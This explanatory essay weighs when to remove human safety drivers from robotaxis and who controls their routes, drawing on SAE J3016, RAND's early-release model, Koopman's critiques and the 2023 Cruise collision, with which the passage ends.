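# When to Remove the Human Driver from Autonomous Vehicles, and Who Then Controls Where They Go

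## What a driverless car decides and what people still decide

In a driverless car, software does all the steering, braking and watching of the road, and nobody on board or at a distance is ready to take the controls. A driverless car that carries paying passengers is usually called a robotaxi. An operator is the company that runs a driverless fleet and sets its policies. The leading American operator, Waymo, began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's research summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

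People disagree about whether to remove human supervisors from the cars as soon as someone judges it safe, or to phase them out after longer testing. They also disagree about whether a car without a driver gives its operator, or the state, too much power over where people go and which route they take. The two disputes are connected because removing the driver also removes the person a passenger could ask to turn or stop.

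### A trip across San Antonio

Suppose a traveller lands at San Antonio's airport in December 2026 and wants to reach a hotel downtown. She enters the address in Waymo's app. She chooses the destination, but it has to be inside Waymo's service area, which covers the airport, downtown, and the north and northeast of the city inside Loop 410, a ring road, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Waymo's *Hailing your trip* explains that she can also move her drop-off point during the ride or add a stop.

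Waymo's software plans the route before the trip starts and shows it on the rider's phone as a blue line. Waymo warns riders that the route may change or get longer if the car meets a situation that is difficult to navigate. The route won't include highways, because Waymo does not use them in San Antonio. A human taxi driver also chooses the roads, but a passenger can argue with him about which ones to take.

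The software alone chooses the lane, speed and following distance. It uses radar, cameras, microphones and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and in ordinary driving nobody approves its moves beforehand. It also picks the exact stopping place at the hotel. Waymo says its cars stop where they can best navigate, so a closed road or a row of parked cars may leave the passenger with a short walk.

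Suppose the car stops because its software classes an object in the lane as too large to drive over. A remote employee looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the car to proceed. The software still does the driving. This example comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Most of the field takes its vocabulary from this engineering standard, better known as J3016.

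### The driving task leaves out the destination

SAE International sorts decisions like these into three layers, a scheme it credits to a 1985 paper by the psychologist John Michon. Strategic decisions cover whether to go, when, where, and by which roads. Tactical decisions cover manoeuvres in traffic, such as whether to overtake and how fast to drive. The operational layer covers the split-second corrections to steering and brakes that a practised driver makes without thinking. The traveller's choice of hotel is strategic, pulling out around a delivery van on the way there is tactical, and holding the car steady in its lane is operational.

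SAE International then defines the "dynamic driving task", or driving task for short, as the tactical and operational layers together, which cover steering, accelerating and braking, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. The definition excludes the top layer, "the strategic functions such as trip scheduling and selection of destinations and waypoints". (A waypoint is a place the route must pass through.) A European glossary entry, FAME's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2025), also excludes these functions.

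A car can therefore be fully driverless without choosing where anyone goes. Software replaces the driver when it performs the entire driving task, which doesn't include choosing a destination. Even the most capable car in the standard, which could handle every mapped road in the United States that a human can drive, goes to the destination its user types in.

The definition does not take the argument much further, because SAE International presents the document as a description of how people use the terms, and a convention about words cannot settle who ought to choose the route. SAE International treats strategic decisions as the user's to make, but in a ride-hailing fleet the user it has in mind is the dispatcher, which in practice means the operator. A passenger, by its definition, has no role in operating the vehicle. It notes that such a fleet may automate timing, route planning and even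 the selection of destinations, in line with purposes the dispatcher sets. An unobjectionable example is presumably an empty car driving to wait where customers are likely. SAE International also lists route selection, along with payment, among the functions of fleet management. People therefore still make the strategic decisions, but they may be people who work for the company.

Owners can also be dispatchers. SAE International gives the example of an owner who sends a car to the airport to fetch the family. Tesla has invited selected customers to buy its two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and plans the first deliveries for December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Much of the worry about operators choosing the road is about fleets, and it would be different if most people owned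 the car they rode in. Tesla, however, expects to keep most Cybercabs in its own fleet.

A passenger in a driverless car has no driver to ask for a change of route. Motor1 reported that a Waymo carrying a rider named Noah started towards his house, then made a U-turn and drove the other way for about 15 minutes. When he asked support whether they could adjust the route, the representative suggested that he cancel, take another car and accept a refund. Most taxi drivers would have turned round. One rider's account is little evidence of how often this happens.

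SAE International strongly discourages the word "control" in this field because saying a driver is no longer in control can suggest that people have lost all authority over the car, when they may only have stopped steering it. The warning is useful in the dispute about operators and the state because "who controls the car" can mean who works the brakes or who picks the road. A passenger can give up working the brakes and still pick the road.

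### Levels, supervisors and safe stops

SAE International defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. Level 1 automates either steering or speed. Level 2 automates both, as in General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, but a person must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the software does all the driving in certain conditions, and a person must take over on request. A Level 4 car, such as Waymo's, needs no one to take over within its set conditions, because it can stop itself when something fails. A Level 5 car would drive itself in all conditions, but IIHS notes that none exists yet.

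A Level 4 designation does not show that a car is ready to drive without a supervisor, so the decision to remove the supervisor must rest on other evidence. Manufacturers assign the level themselves, according to what they intend the system to do, and SAE International states that no complete test could establish it. A car designed for Level 4 remains a Level 4 car while a trained employee sits at the wheel and corrects its mistakes. Nor does the level indicate much about how difficult the driving is, since airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades.

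A safety driver is a trained employee who sits at the wheel of an automated car during testing, watches the road and can take over. Driving with a safety driver on board is called supervised testing.

The employee who identified the empty bag was providing remote assistance, SAE International's term for advice or authorisation given remotely to a car that is still driving itself. The assistant might draw a new path around unannounced roadworks for the software to follow. Someone who steers or brakes from a distance in real time is a remote driver, and a system that relies on such a person to rescue it, even occasionally, counts as Level 3. Remote assistance also excludes choosing destinations, which is a dispatcher's job, although SAE International allows one person to do both.

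The maker of every Level 4 car designs it for certain places, roads, weather and hours, called its operating conditions (technically, its "operational design domain"). These mostly reflect what the technology can handle, but SAE International adds in a footnote that business considerations, such as revenue and risk management, may also shape them.

Regulators can further limit which roads driverless cars use. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several had entered active construction zones, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in all its other markets. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) noted that losing the freeways could change the cars' routes, the length of rides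 and their cost compared with Uber or Lyft. The department's safety decision therefore also restricted the routes Waymo passengers could take across Los Angeles.

When a Level 4 car cannot or should not continue a trip, it brings itself to what SAE International calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Depending on the failure and the road, the car may pull onto the shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, or it may stop in its lane. A car blocking a lane can therefore satisfy the definition. Passengers may also be able to demand a stop. SAE International mentions an emergency lever for this purpose in a car that has no controls for a human driver. What riders can do in the cars now on the road varies by company.

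### Who runs without a human on board in December 2026

Waymo has the largest driverless service in the United States. A Bloomberg report of 2 December, carried in The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*, put its fleet at 4,000 vehicles in 15 US cities. Earlier in the year, Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. IIHS found that Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four of its cities, though the data only ran to the end of 2024.

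Waymo removes the human supervisors from its cars city by city, and it also puts them back. In July, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) listed San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver as the next to lose them, and by December the company was selling rides in Las Vegas. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reported that Waymo had offered freeway trips in only five of its 15 areas before the November pause, and that it was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. On city streets, its cars carry passengers with nobody in front. Removing the driver is therefore reversible, and whether a car has one can depend on the road.

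For much of the year, it was harder to establish whether Tesla's cars were running unsupervised. Tesla began with supervised rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, and as late as August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that supervision might have ended there. Tesla's cars in Dallas have run around the clock with nobody in the driver's seat since 11 November, according to *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), from the Tesla enthusiast site Teslarati. The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel for a safety driver to use, carries the public in Austin and Dallas and should reach Miami on 12 December. Tesla offers rides only in Texas and Florida.

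Texas had 1,507 Tesla vehicles on its register of driverless cars in mid-November, compared with 1,321 Waymo vehicles, but a registered car may not be carrying anyone. Tesla announced in December that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not determine whether the total included miles with a supervisor.

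Amazon's Zoox runs a carriage-style vehicle with no driver's seat and recently began taking bookings through Uber's app in Las Vegas. At the end of July the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration exempted it from parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers and rear visibility, which were written for vehicles in which somebody needs to see out. It was the first such exemption for a commercial robotaxi. The law firm Hunton (2026) cautioned that Zoox still needs each state's permission before it launches a commercial service there.

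Motional, which Hyundai backs, is the newest entrant. Uber had offered rides in Motional's cars in Las Vegas since March with a human behind the wheel, and on 2 December the companies announced that they were removing that person. The cars serve only downtown, designated pick-up points on the Strip, and certain shopping and entertainment areas. Laura Major, Motional's chief executive, said the company prioritizes the places with the most rider demand. The business considerations in SAE International's footnote therefore already help determine where a passenger can go.

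London has not reached that point. Uber began limited passenger trips there in September in cars that run on software from Wayve, a British company. Eastern Eye reports that a safety driver still sits in the front seat. The taxi app Freenow by Lyft is testing about 24 cars from Baidu, the Chinese technology company, in the borough of Brent, and hopes to offer fully driverless rides in them as early as next year.

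## The case for removing the human driver as soon as the car is judged safe

The safety driver in a London test car sits in the front seat to prevent crashes. People who want to remove that driver soon argue that waiting leads to more deaths. Human drivers in the United States kill more than 36,000 people a year, according to GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), a statement from the association of state highway safety offices. If software can drive the same miles with fewer deaths, each year that people keep driving them adds deaths the software would have prevented. Supporters also expect the software to improve faster in wide use than in testing, because more cars on more roads encounter more of the unusual situations it has to learn to handle.

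Mark Rosekind, then the chief American road-safety regulator, argued at a symposium in 2016 that "if we wait for perfect, we'll be waiting for a very, very long time." *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), published by the American research institute RAND, quotes him and adds that human error causes more than 90 percent of crashes. That leaves a lot of room for improvement, but it does not show that software would avoid those crashes without causing others.

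The argument for removing the driver depends mostly on an unstated assumption that doing so would let driverless cars spread faster. A car with a safety driver already drives itself, and it may be as safe as the same car without one, so keeping the driver leads to more deaths only if it keeps the fleet small. It probably does, because the operator has to pay someone to sit in every car, as a taxi company does, and buy the sensors as well. RAND noted in 2017 that developers had only small fleets with safety drivers and so were not gathering miles very quickly.

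### RAND's model of early and late release

The best-known attempt to estimate the lives at stake is RAND's 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. It compares three possible rules, which would let consumers use driverless cars once they are 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than the average human driver.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates each year's road deaths with and without driverless cars. The user supplies the assumptions: how much Americans will drive, how much safer human-driven cars will become, when driverless cars arrive and how widely they spread, whether they lead people to travel more, how safe they are at first and later on, and whether cars already on the road can receive the improved software. The model does not predict how fast people will adopt driverless cars or how fast the cars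 will improve.

The researchers modeled 500 of these futures. In most of them, early release saved more lives in the near term. In the long term, waiting never saved more lives than early release, and at best saved about as many. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives over time* (2017) reported that the 10 percent rule would prevent thousands more deaths than the stricter rules over 15 years, and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30. In many of the long-term cases, the difference exceeded half a million lives.

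RAND worked through two of the futures in detail.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers can buy the cars from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, against the average driver | 10% safer | about 90% safer |
| Cars are about 90% safer by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Cars introduced 20 years later spread faster because buyers trust them more, but they still save 520,000 fewer lives than cars introduced earlier, an average of 26,000 for each year of delay.

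Most of this loss comes from starting a slow process of adoption late, and RAND calls time the most important factor. Learning on the road accounts for less of it, since it brings the 90 percent mark forward by only five years, from 2040 to 2035. If developers could have improved as quickly in testing, the late cars would have gone on sale in 2035, still 15 years after the early ones.

The model is now a piece of history. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020. But the 68 percent reduction in crashes that IIHS found for Waymo puts the best current fleet near RAND's middle threshold of 75 percent. (RAND's results are about deaths, so the match is loose.)

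In RAND's analysis, waiting did about as well as early deployment only where safety improved rapidly without widespread deployment, a condition Kalra and Groves thought implausible. Waymo's record bears on that judgement, because it reached 68 percent with taxis in four cities, far short of widespread consumer use. But Waymo chose the streets and had already removed the safety drivers from these cars, so its record doesn't show that supervised testing alone would have been enough.

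Waymo's success complicates the case for releasing other companies' cars early. RAND compared every car with a human driver, and releasing a mediocre car early does save lives when it replaces human driving. But in a city where Waymo already operates, a newcomer in 2026 may take some of its riders from Waymo instead. If the 68 percent figure held for deaths, a passenger who switched from a Waymo to a car only 10 percent safer than a human driver would be in a car almost three times as deadly per mile.

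### What a year of delay costs

A rough estimate of the deaths driverless cars would prevent is the number of deaths expected without them, multiplied by the share of miles they would drive and by the fraction of deaths they would avoid on those miles.

Suppose that 40,000 people die on American roads each year and that driverless cars take over 10 percent of the miles. With human drivers, about 4,000 people would die on those miles each year. If the cars were twice as safe, about 2,000 would die, so reaching that 10 percent share a year later would mean about 2,000 more deaths. If the cars were only 10 percent safer, the same delay would mean about 400 more deaths.

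This assumes that deaths are spread evenly across all miles and that driverless miles replace human ones. The second assumption could fail. If rides became so cheap and easy that people travelled twice as far in these cars, halving the death rate per mile would leave the number of deaths unchanged. Kalra and Groves include the effect on travel among their inputs for this reason.

Ten percent of American miles is also far more than any driverless fleet covers today. Waymo gives about 500,000 paid rides a week, or 26 million a year. If the average ride were ten miles long, which is probably generous, Waymo would cover 260 million miles a year. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a RAND commentary by Kalra, gives the American death rate as roughly one per 100 million miles. At that rate, even a flawless Waymo fleet would save only two or three lives a year.

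A year's delay today would lead to thousands of deaths only if it made the whole expansion a year late. The country would then reach every later stage a year behind schedule, including the stage at which driverless cars do most of the driving. If 40,000 people a year would otherwise die on the roads, driverless cars that are 90 percent safer than people and drive 80 percent of miles would save 28,800 lives a year. That is close to the 26,000 lives lost per year of delay in RAND's two scenarios.

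It is much less certain that an extra year with safety drivers would delay everything by a year. If factories, permits or customers' trust limit how fast the cars spread, an operator could build cars and map cities while its employees stayed in the front seat, and it might lose very little time. If the cost of safety drivers' wages is the limit, it could lose the full year. Anyone who says that a particular delay is killing people needs to show that it slows the spread of the cars, which the toll of human driving can't establish alone.

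### Whether a backlash could cancel the gain

A fatal crash soon after release might turn the public against driverless cars altogether. RAND quotes Kalra's warning that a major backlash could halt the industry, which might cause the greatest loss of life.

Suppose, as in the illustration above, that releasing the cars a year early saves 2,000 lives but creates some chance of a three-year halt. During the halt, 6,000 people would die whom the cars would have saved. The expected loss is 6,000 multiplied by the probability of the halt, which equals the 2,000 lives saved when that probability is one in three. Early release therefore saves lives on average only if the probability is below one in three.

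The 2,000 figure cancels out because it measures both the gain and the loss. The break-even risk is therefore the year gained divided by the years lost, so it depends heavily on how long the halt would last. Groves worried that the technology might go "on ice for 20 years", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*. A one-in-twenty risk of a halt that long would erase the benefit of going a year early.

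However, a fatal crash could also set off a backlash after a careful release, so only the additional risk from releasing early should count. If waiting a year cut the chance of a three-year halt from 30 percent to 20 percent, it would avoid an expected 600 deaths but fail to save 2,000 lives. The objection holds only if the extra year makes a backlash much less likely, and opponents of early release rarely estimate by how much.

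American regulators have so far imposed narrower stops than a nationwide halt for every company, which makes such a halt look unlikely. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 while Waymo kept running, and the state's freeway ban in November 2026 still let Waymo's cars drive on city streets. But Waymo provides most of the rides, so stopping it alone would still stop much of the industry.

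Kalra and Groves qualified their conclusion because of this risk. In a passage of their report quoted by Canadian Underwriter, they warn that requiring a car to be only just better than average may be too permissive, given what society expects of machines. They suggest that a middle ground may save the most lives overall. People still often cite the report as an endorsement of the 10 percent rule, and Kalra did say at the time that being "just moderately safer" than a human driver was a sensible standard.

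### Criticisms of the model

In the model, the user sets how much safer a car is when it goes on sale, such as 10 percent. A regulator cannot be certain of that figure. The blog post *Rand's AV Study* (2017), whose writer disclaims any expertise in statistics, asked who would be able to recognise the break-even point and whether anyone would listen to them. RAND conceded that there was no accepted method for telling whether a car was safer than a human driver.

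Kalra had already used this problem as a reason for early release. In her 2016 commentary, she calculated that proving the cars' safety on fatalities would take more than 12 years with a fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock, but about six weeks with 10,000. Regulators who demand proof before allowing a large fleet may therefore never get it. She is right, but a larger fleet also does more harm in those weeks if the cars are worse drivers than people.

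Uncertainty about how safe the cars are weakens the 10 percent rule more than the general case for early release. In the earlier example, driverless cars take 10 percent of the miles. If regulators believe the cars are 10 percent safer and they are really 10 percent more dangerous, an expected saving of 400 lives a year becomes a loss of 400. If regulators believe the cars are 75 percent safer and the true figure is 55 percent, the cars still save 2,200 lives a year. A safety margin protects against measurement errors, and the cars can have one while still being far from perfect. This is a better reason for a middle threshold than the public's dislike of machine errors, because it would hold even if the public had no such dislike.

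Critics also object that the model counts deaths and little else. This is only partly fair, since Kalra and Groves say users can run it on injuries or crashes. But a total doesn't show who gets hurt. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's point that greater safety for one group may come at the expense of another. If a fleet prevented 2,200 deaths among people in cars but caused 200 more among cyclists, the total would show only 2,000 lives saved.

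Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, treat lower overall risk as one requirement among several. They would also ask whether the cars shift risk onto vulnerable people and whether the software drives negligently. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* mentions robotaxis that block fire engines or pass stopped school buses, which can be dangerous without appearing in injury counts. Even with these problems, delay still does harm. A regulator could accept that a fleet saves lives and still insist that it stop for school buses, and the company could often fix such a fault without taking every car off the road.

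The link between learning and deployment is more open to dispute. Defenders of early release compare the cars to teenage drivers. *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* points out that society lets teenagers drive, although they are among the most dangerous people on the road, because they can't otherwise become safe adult drivers. Kalra made a similar comparison. In 2016 she even considered releasing cars slightly worse than human drivers, because they might surpass human drivers sooner and save more lives in the end.

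The comparison with teenage drivers is stronger in one respect than it looks, because a software update can spread a lesson to every car, while a teenager's lesson stays with that teenager. But a software fault can spread to every car too, unlike a teenager's bad habits. A supervised car also records the same roads and sensor data as an empty one, so deployment mainly adds more miles. How much each extra mile improves safety is an assumption in RAND's model, not a result.

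A 10 percent rule also doesn't require anyone to keep improving the cars, although in RAND's early scenario they go from 10 to 90 percent safer in 15 years. Kalra herself warned in 2016 that manufacturers might make cars only as safe as the standard required. A standard that rose over time would address this and still allow early release.

Bailey and Erickson (2019) argue in *Selling AI* that promoters' constant talk of safety has largely silenced discussion of other ways to reduce road deaths. Zipper (2026), in a Bloomberg article, mocked the "wide-eyed boosters" who imply that regulations holding back robotaxis are effectively killing people. Other safety measures would reduce the number of lives lost to delay. If lower speed limits and better roads halved American road deaths to 20,000, driverless cars would save 1,000 lives in the earlier example instead of 2,000. But a city can lower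 its speed limits and admit driverless cars in the same year, so the alternatives are only a weak reason to wait.

When RAND published the work, Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company he had co-founded, and he had earlier worked on Google's driverless car. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the report. A better safeguard than the disclosure is that the model's inputs are public and anyone can change them.

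### The comparison with a medical trial

Researchers sometimes end a medical trial early because the treatment is working so well that it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo. In a New York Times article in late 2025, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argued that the evidence on driverless cars has reached that point, and he called their rapid expansion a public health imperative. In NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), he describes knowing that nobody at his trauma centre could help a teenager who had been thrown through a windscreen in a crash.

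In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security writer Schneier set Slotkin's article beside *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, which uses the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. The book argues that if a drug trial had led to as many deaths as driverless cars have, somebody would surely have halted it and investigated. It adds that a drug company could not excuse deaths in a cancer trial by saying that people would die of cancer anyway. Schneier found both arguments compelling.

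People often die during cancer trials, and the researchers continue if fewer die with the drug than without it. Judging a fleet's death count likewise requires comparing it with the deaths human drivers would have caused over the same miles. The author has a better case for wanting serious investigations, but those don't require stopping the fleet.

Slotkin's version, which compares Waymo's results to a drug trial, has different problems. A successful trial supports the drug tested, for the kind of patient who took it, and Waymo's results likewise support Waymo's cars on the sort of roads where it collected them. They don't show that Tesla's or Motional's software is safe, and despite them Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in 2026. Trials also assign patients to treatments at random, and an independent committee usually monitors the results under rules agreed beforehand.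 Waymo chose its own streets, and the pedestrians crossing them did not consent to take part.

Taken strictly, the medical comparison supports expanding a fleet within the conditions where it has proved safe, while outsiders monitor the data. This would still let Waymo grow a great deal. The comparison gives much less support to a company that wants to remove its safety drivers because a competitor's cars have done well.

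Statistics did not remove all of Slotkin's own doubts. About a month after his article appeared, he was alone in the back of a driverless car that had stopped. He writes in Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that he began filming and wondered whether he had been too certain. The car had done what it was supposed to do, but he could not quite stop feeling that it was broken.

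### When human driving itself becomes wrong

If it is wrong to delay the introduction of a car that is safer than a human driver, it may also be wrong for people to keep driving once that car is available. The philosophers Sparrow and Howard (2017) reach this conclusion in *When human beings are like drunk robots*. They had noticed that every engineer's talk they attended on driverless cars opened with the number of people killed on the roads, and they decided to take the moral claim behind it seriously.

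Sparrow and Howard begin with the people outside the car. An adult may have the right to risk her own life, but she has a much weaker right to risk the lives of strangers who haven't agreed to it. Society tolerates the danger of ordinary driving because people need to get around, but not the unnecessary danger that drunk driving adds. Once a car can make the same journey more safely by itself, a human driver also adds unnecessary danger. Taking the wheel is then morally equivalent to handing the car to a drunk robot, and Sparrow and Howard think the law should eventually forbid it.

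By the same reasoning, they say it is unethical to sell driverless cars while the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. This rules out Kalra's idea of releasing cars that drive slightly worse than people so that the cars can learn.

They also see a problem with the phrase "safer than the average driver". A small number of young or reckless drivers cause most fatal crashes, so a car can be safer than the average and still be more dangerous than most drivers. If nine drivers each have a risk of 1 and a tenth has a risk of 11, their average risk is 2. A car with a risk of 1.5 would cut the group's total risk from 20 to 15 if all ten used it, but it would be 50% more dangerous than nine of the drivers it replaced.

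Someone who judges a policy by its total consequences would release that car immediately, but someone who thinks a government owes something to each person might refuse to trade the nine careful drivers' safety for the others' benefit and wait until the car was safer than most drivers, or even the best. Sparrow and Howard favor release because they think governments should look at totals in public health. They also expect the problem to be brief, since engineers who can make a car safer than the average driver should soon be able to make one safer than the best. In the invented example, a car 68 percent safer than average would have a risk of 0.64, lower than that of any of the ten drivers. The problem is real for a 10 percent rule but may already be fading for the best fleet.

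Sparrow and Howard's prediction of a ban on human driving is weaker than their moral argument. Speed limiters would save many lives too, but the public has never demanded them in every car. They reply that a limiter takes something away from drivers, while a driverless car frees them from a chore. That is true for commuters in traffic, but less so for people who enjoy driving or want to be able to take over. Sparrow and Howard accept that a sudden ban is politically unlikely and expect courts and insurers to apply pressure first. Someone hurt by a driver who had switched off a safer automated system could sue for negligence, and insurance would cost less for people who gave up the option of driving.

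The law they consider most plausible would require new cars to drive themselves and have no manual controls. They also expect most people to stop owning cars and buy rides from companies with large fleets. A passenger who disliked her operator's route could not then drive herself instead.

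## The case for longer supervised testing

Sparrow and Howard assume that someone can tell when a car has become safer than a human driver, and that being safer is enough to justify releasing it. People who want to keep safety drivers for longer doubt both assumptions. Philip Koopman has made the fullest case for longer testing. He has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years and was the main author of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles.

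In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman says that once a car does no more harm on average than human drivers, it should not be held back just to reach a still lower crash rate. But he treats lower average harm as only a starting point.

### What a lower total can hide

Koopman imagines that every car in the United States becomes driverless tomorrow and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children killed on school-zone crossings by cars that were speeding and had just run a red light. He doesn't expect this to happen, but uses it to show that a lower death total alone can't establish that a fleet is safe enough. He calls patterns like this one "risk hot spots".

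In another of his examples, robotaxi passengers never die, but pedestrians die three times as often as they do now. About 7,500 pedestrians died on American roads in 2022, so that number would rise to about 22,500. Total road deaths would fall by almost half, but people who couldn't afford the rides would face a much higher risk on foot.

Someone who wants safety drivers removed sooner could reply that, in the school-crossing example, keeping human drivers would mean 30,000 more deaths a year. That is a good reason to leave the cars on the road while engineers fix the fault, but a weaker reason to have released them with the fault, because a safety driver could have braked at the red lights during testing and reported the problem.

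Koopman would require a fleet to meet a minimum standard for each kind of safety. He borrows this approach from Herbert Simon, who called it "satisficing". His list of requirements is only an example, and he expects other people to want a say in it.

| Requirement | What Koopman asks of the fleet |
|---|---|
| Overall risk | No more harm than comparable human-driven vehicles |
| Defensive driving | Avoids crashes as well as a competent professional driver |
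| Risk transfer | No substantial extra risk for any identifiable group of road users |
| Defects | No unresolved fault of the kind that leads to a recall |
| Road rules | Obeys them, with the exceptions a reasonable driver would make |
| Negligence | No behaviour that could cost a human driver their licence |
| Standards | Conforms to the industry's safety and security standards |
| Transport as a whole | No rise in total harm from extra travel or from drawing people off public transport |

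Under these rules, a fleet that would prevent hundreds of deaths a year might have to wait because it sometimes drives past stopped school buses. Koopman accepts in a footnote that meeting the other requirements may mean saving somewhat fewer lives at first. He is also partly predicting what the public will tolerate, and his opponents could agree with that prediction but still think the public would be wrong.

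Longer supervised testing would help with only some of the problems on the list. A safety driver who has to brake for a school bus catches a breach of the road rules before it hurts anyone. But a shift of risk towards cyclists might show up only over many more miles than a test fleet drives. A test fleet also cannot show whether cheap rides will draw people away from buses. Even if they do, as a reader of Koopman's essay replied, trips that people could not otherwise have made have some value, which society would have to weigh against the added risk.

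### The average driver as a low bar

In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), Koopman told a congressional subcommittee that the American rate of about one death per 100 million miles includes drunk and distracted drivers, people without seat belts, and cars too old to have modern safety features. A new robotaxi with automatic emergency braking, driving slowly on good roads, could beat that average without driving especially well. He also said the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board had refuted the claim that human error causes 94 percent of crashes. RAND used a similar figure to argue for early release.

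Koopman criticizes the American recall system, which looks for specific defects, by asking what would happen if all the cars in a city drove like an average 18-year-old. No single fault would justify a recall, but the roads could become more dangerous than they are now, because today's young drivers are a small share of traffic and improve within a few years. Such a fleet would also perform worse than the average driver, so the example doesn't show that matching the average driver is too low a standard.

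Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* makes that further claim and compares the cars with public transport instead, citing transport researcher Todd Litman's estimate that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of transit riders. It also reports that the 68 percent reduction in crashes that IIHS found for Waymo was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, although inconsistent police reporting may explain part of the gap. A car can therefore be far safer than human drivers in one city and only moderately safer in another.

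Waymo welcomed the IIHS study as confirmation of its own peer-reviewed research. Supporters of early removal can add that a driverless car should be compared with whatever it replaces. Drunk drivers belong in the comparison if robotaxis take them off the road, and someone leaving a bar is a likely customer. For a passenger who would otherwise take a bus, Litman's figure is more relevant. The average driver is a rough compromise between these cases, and a regulator who sets a higher standard needs to count the people who will keep driving themselves until driverless cars meet it.

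### People who never agreed to the risk

The consent argument for longer supervised testing is that a company developing its software on public streets is running an experiment, and that people who haven't agreed to take part shouldn't bear the risk. Uber's customers in Las Vegas can always choose a human-driven car instead of a robotaxi, according to The Straits Times, but a pedestrian crossing in front of a robotaxi has no such choice. Koopman made a version of this argument in 2023, when he warned Congress that weak American rules would let foreign companies use the public as "testing guinea pigs".

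The argument for deploying driverless cars without pedestrians' consent assumes that the company has estimated the risk correctly. If the car is safer than the driver it replaces, pedestrians are better off, and it would be odd to need their permission. Nobody asks them to consent to teenage drivers either, and traffic would stop if each of them had a veto. But while nobody knows whether the company's estimate is right, pedestrians bear the uncertainty, and the company collects most of the reward if the cars succeed.

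The argument from consent gives little direct support to longer supervised testing, because other road users never agreed to share the road with a supervised test car either. A safety driver may reduce their risk, but that supports longer testing on grounds of safety rather than consent. It is more plausible that the public consents collectively, through a legislature or regulator that can also refuse. Koopman's essay moves toward this view when it says that the people affected should help set the thresholds, though they might well choose a short test.

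### Commercial pressure and the Cruise collision

A company's need for money can affect when it removes its safety drivers. Koopman told Congress that companies had a large incentive to cut corners and "bet on getting lucky" to meet their milestones and raise the next round of funding. He added that forcing injured people into private arbitration makes each injury cheaper for the manufacturer and can keep defects out of public view.

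A serious crash can also ruin a company, which gives it a commercial reason to be careful. This risk probably restrains a rich company with a reputation to protect more than one that will run out of money unless it shows investors a car driving without a human driver. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, faced both pressures.

Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, at night and in part of the city. On 10 August 2023, the state's passenger-transport regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), authorised services by Cruise and Waymo, according to its proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026). The companies could charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the Department of Motor Vehicles told the company to halve its fleet.

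On 2 October, a human driver struck a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classed the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath the car, as Streetsblog USA notes. She survived with serious injuries. Pulling out of traffic is one of the ordinary ways for a driverless car to reach a minimal risk condition, but in this case it made the situation more dangerous.

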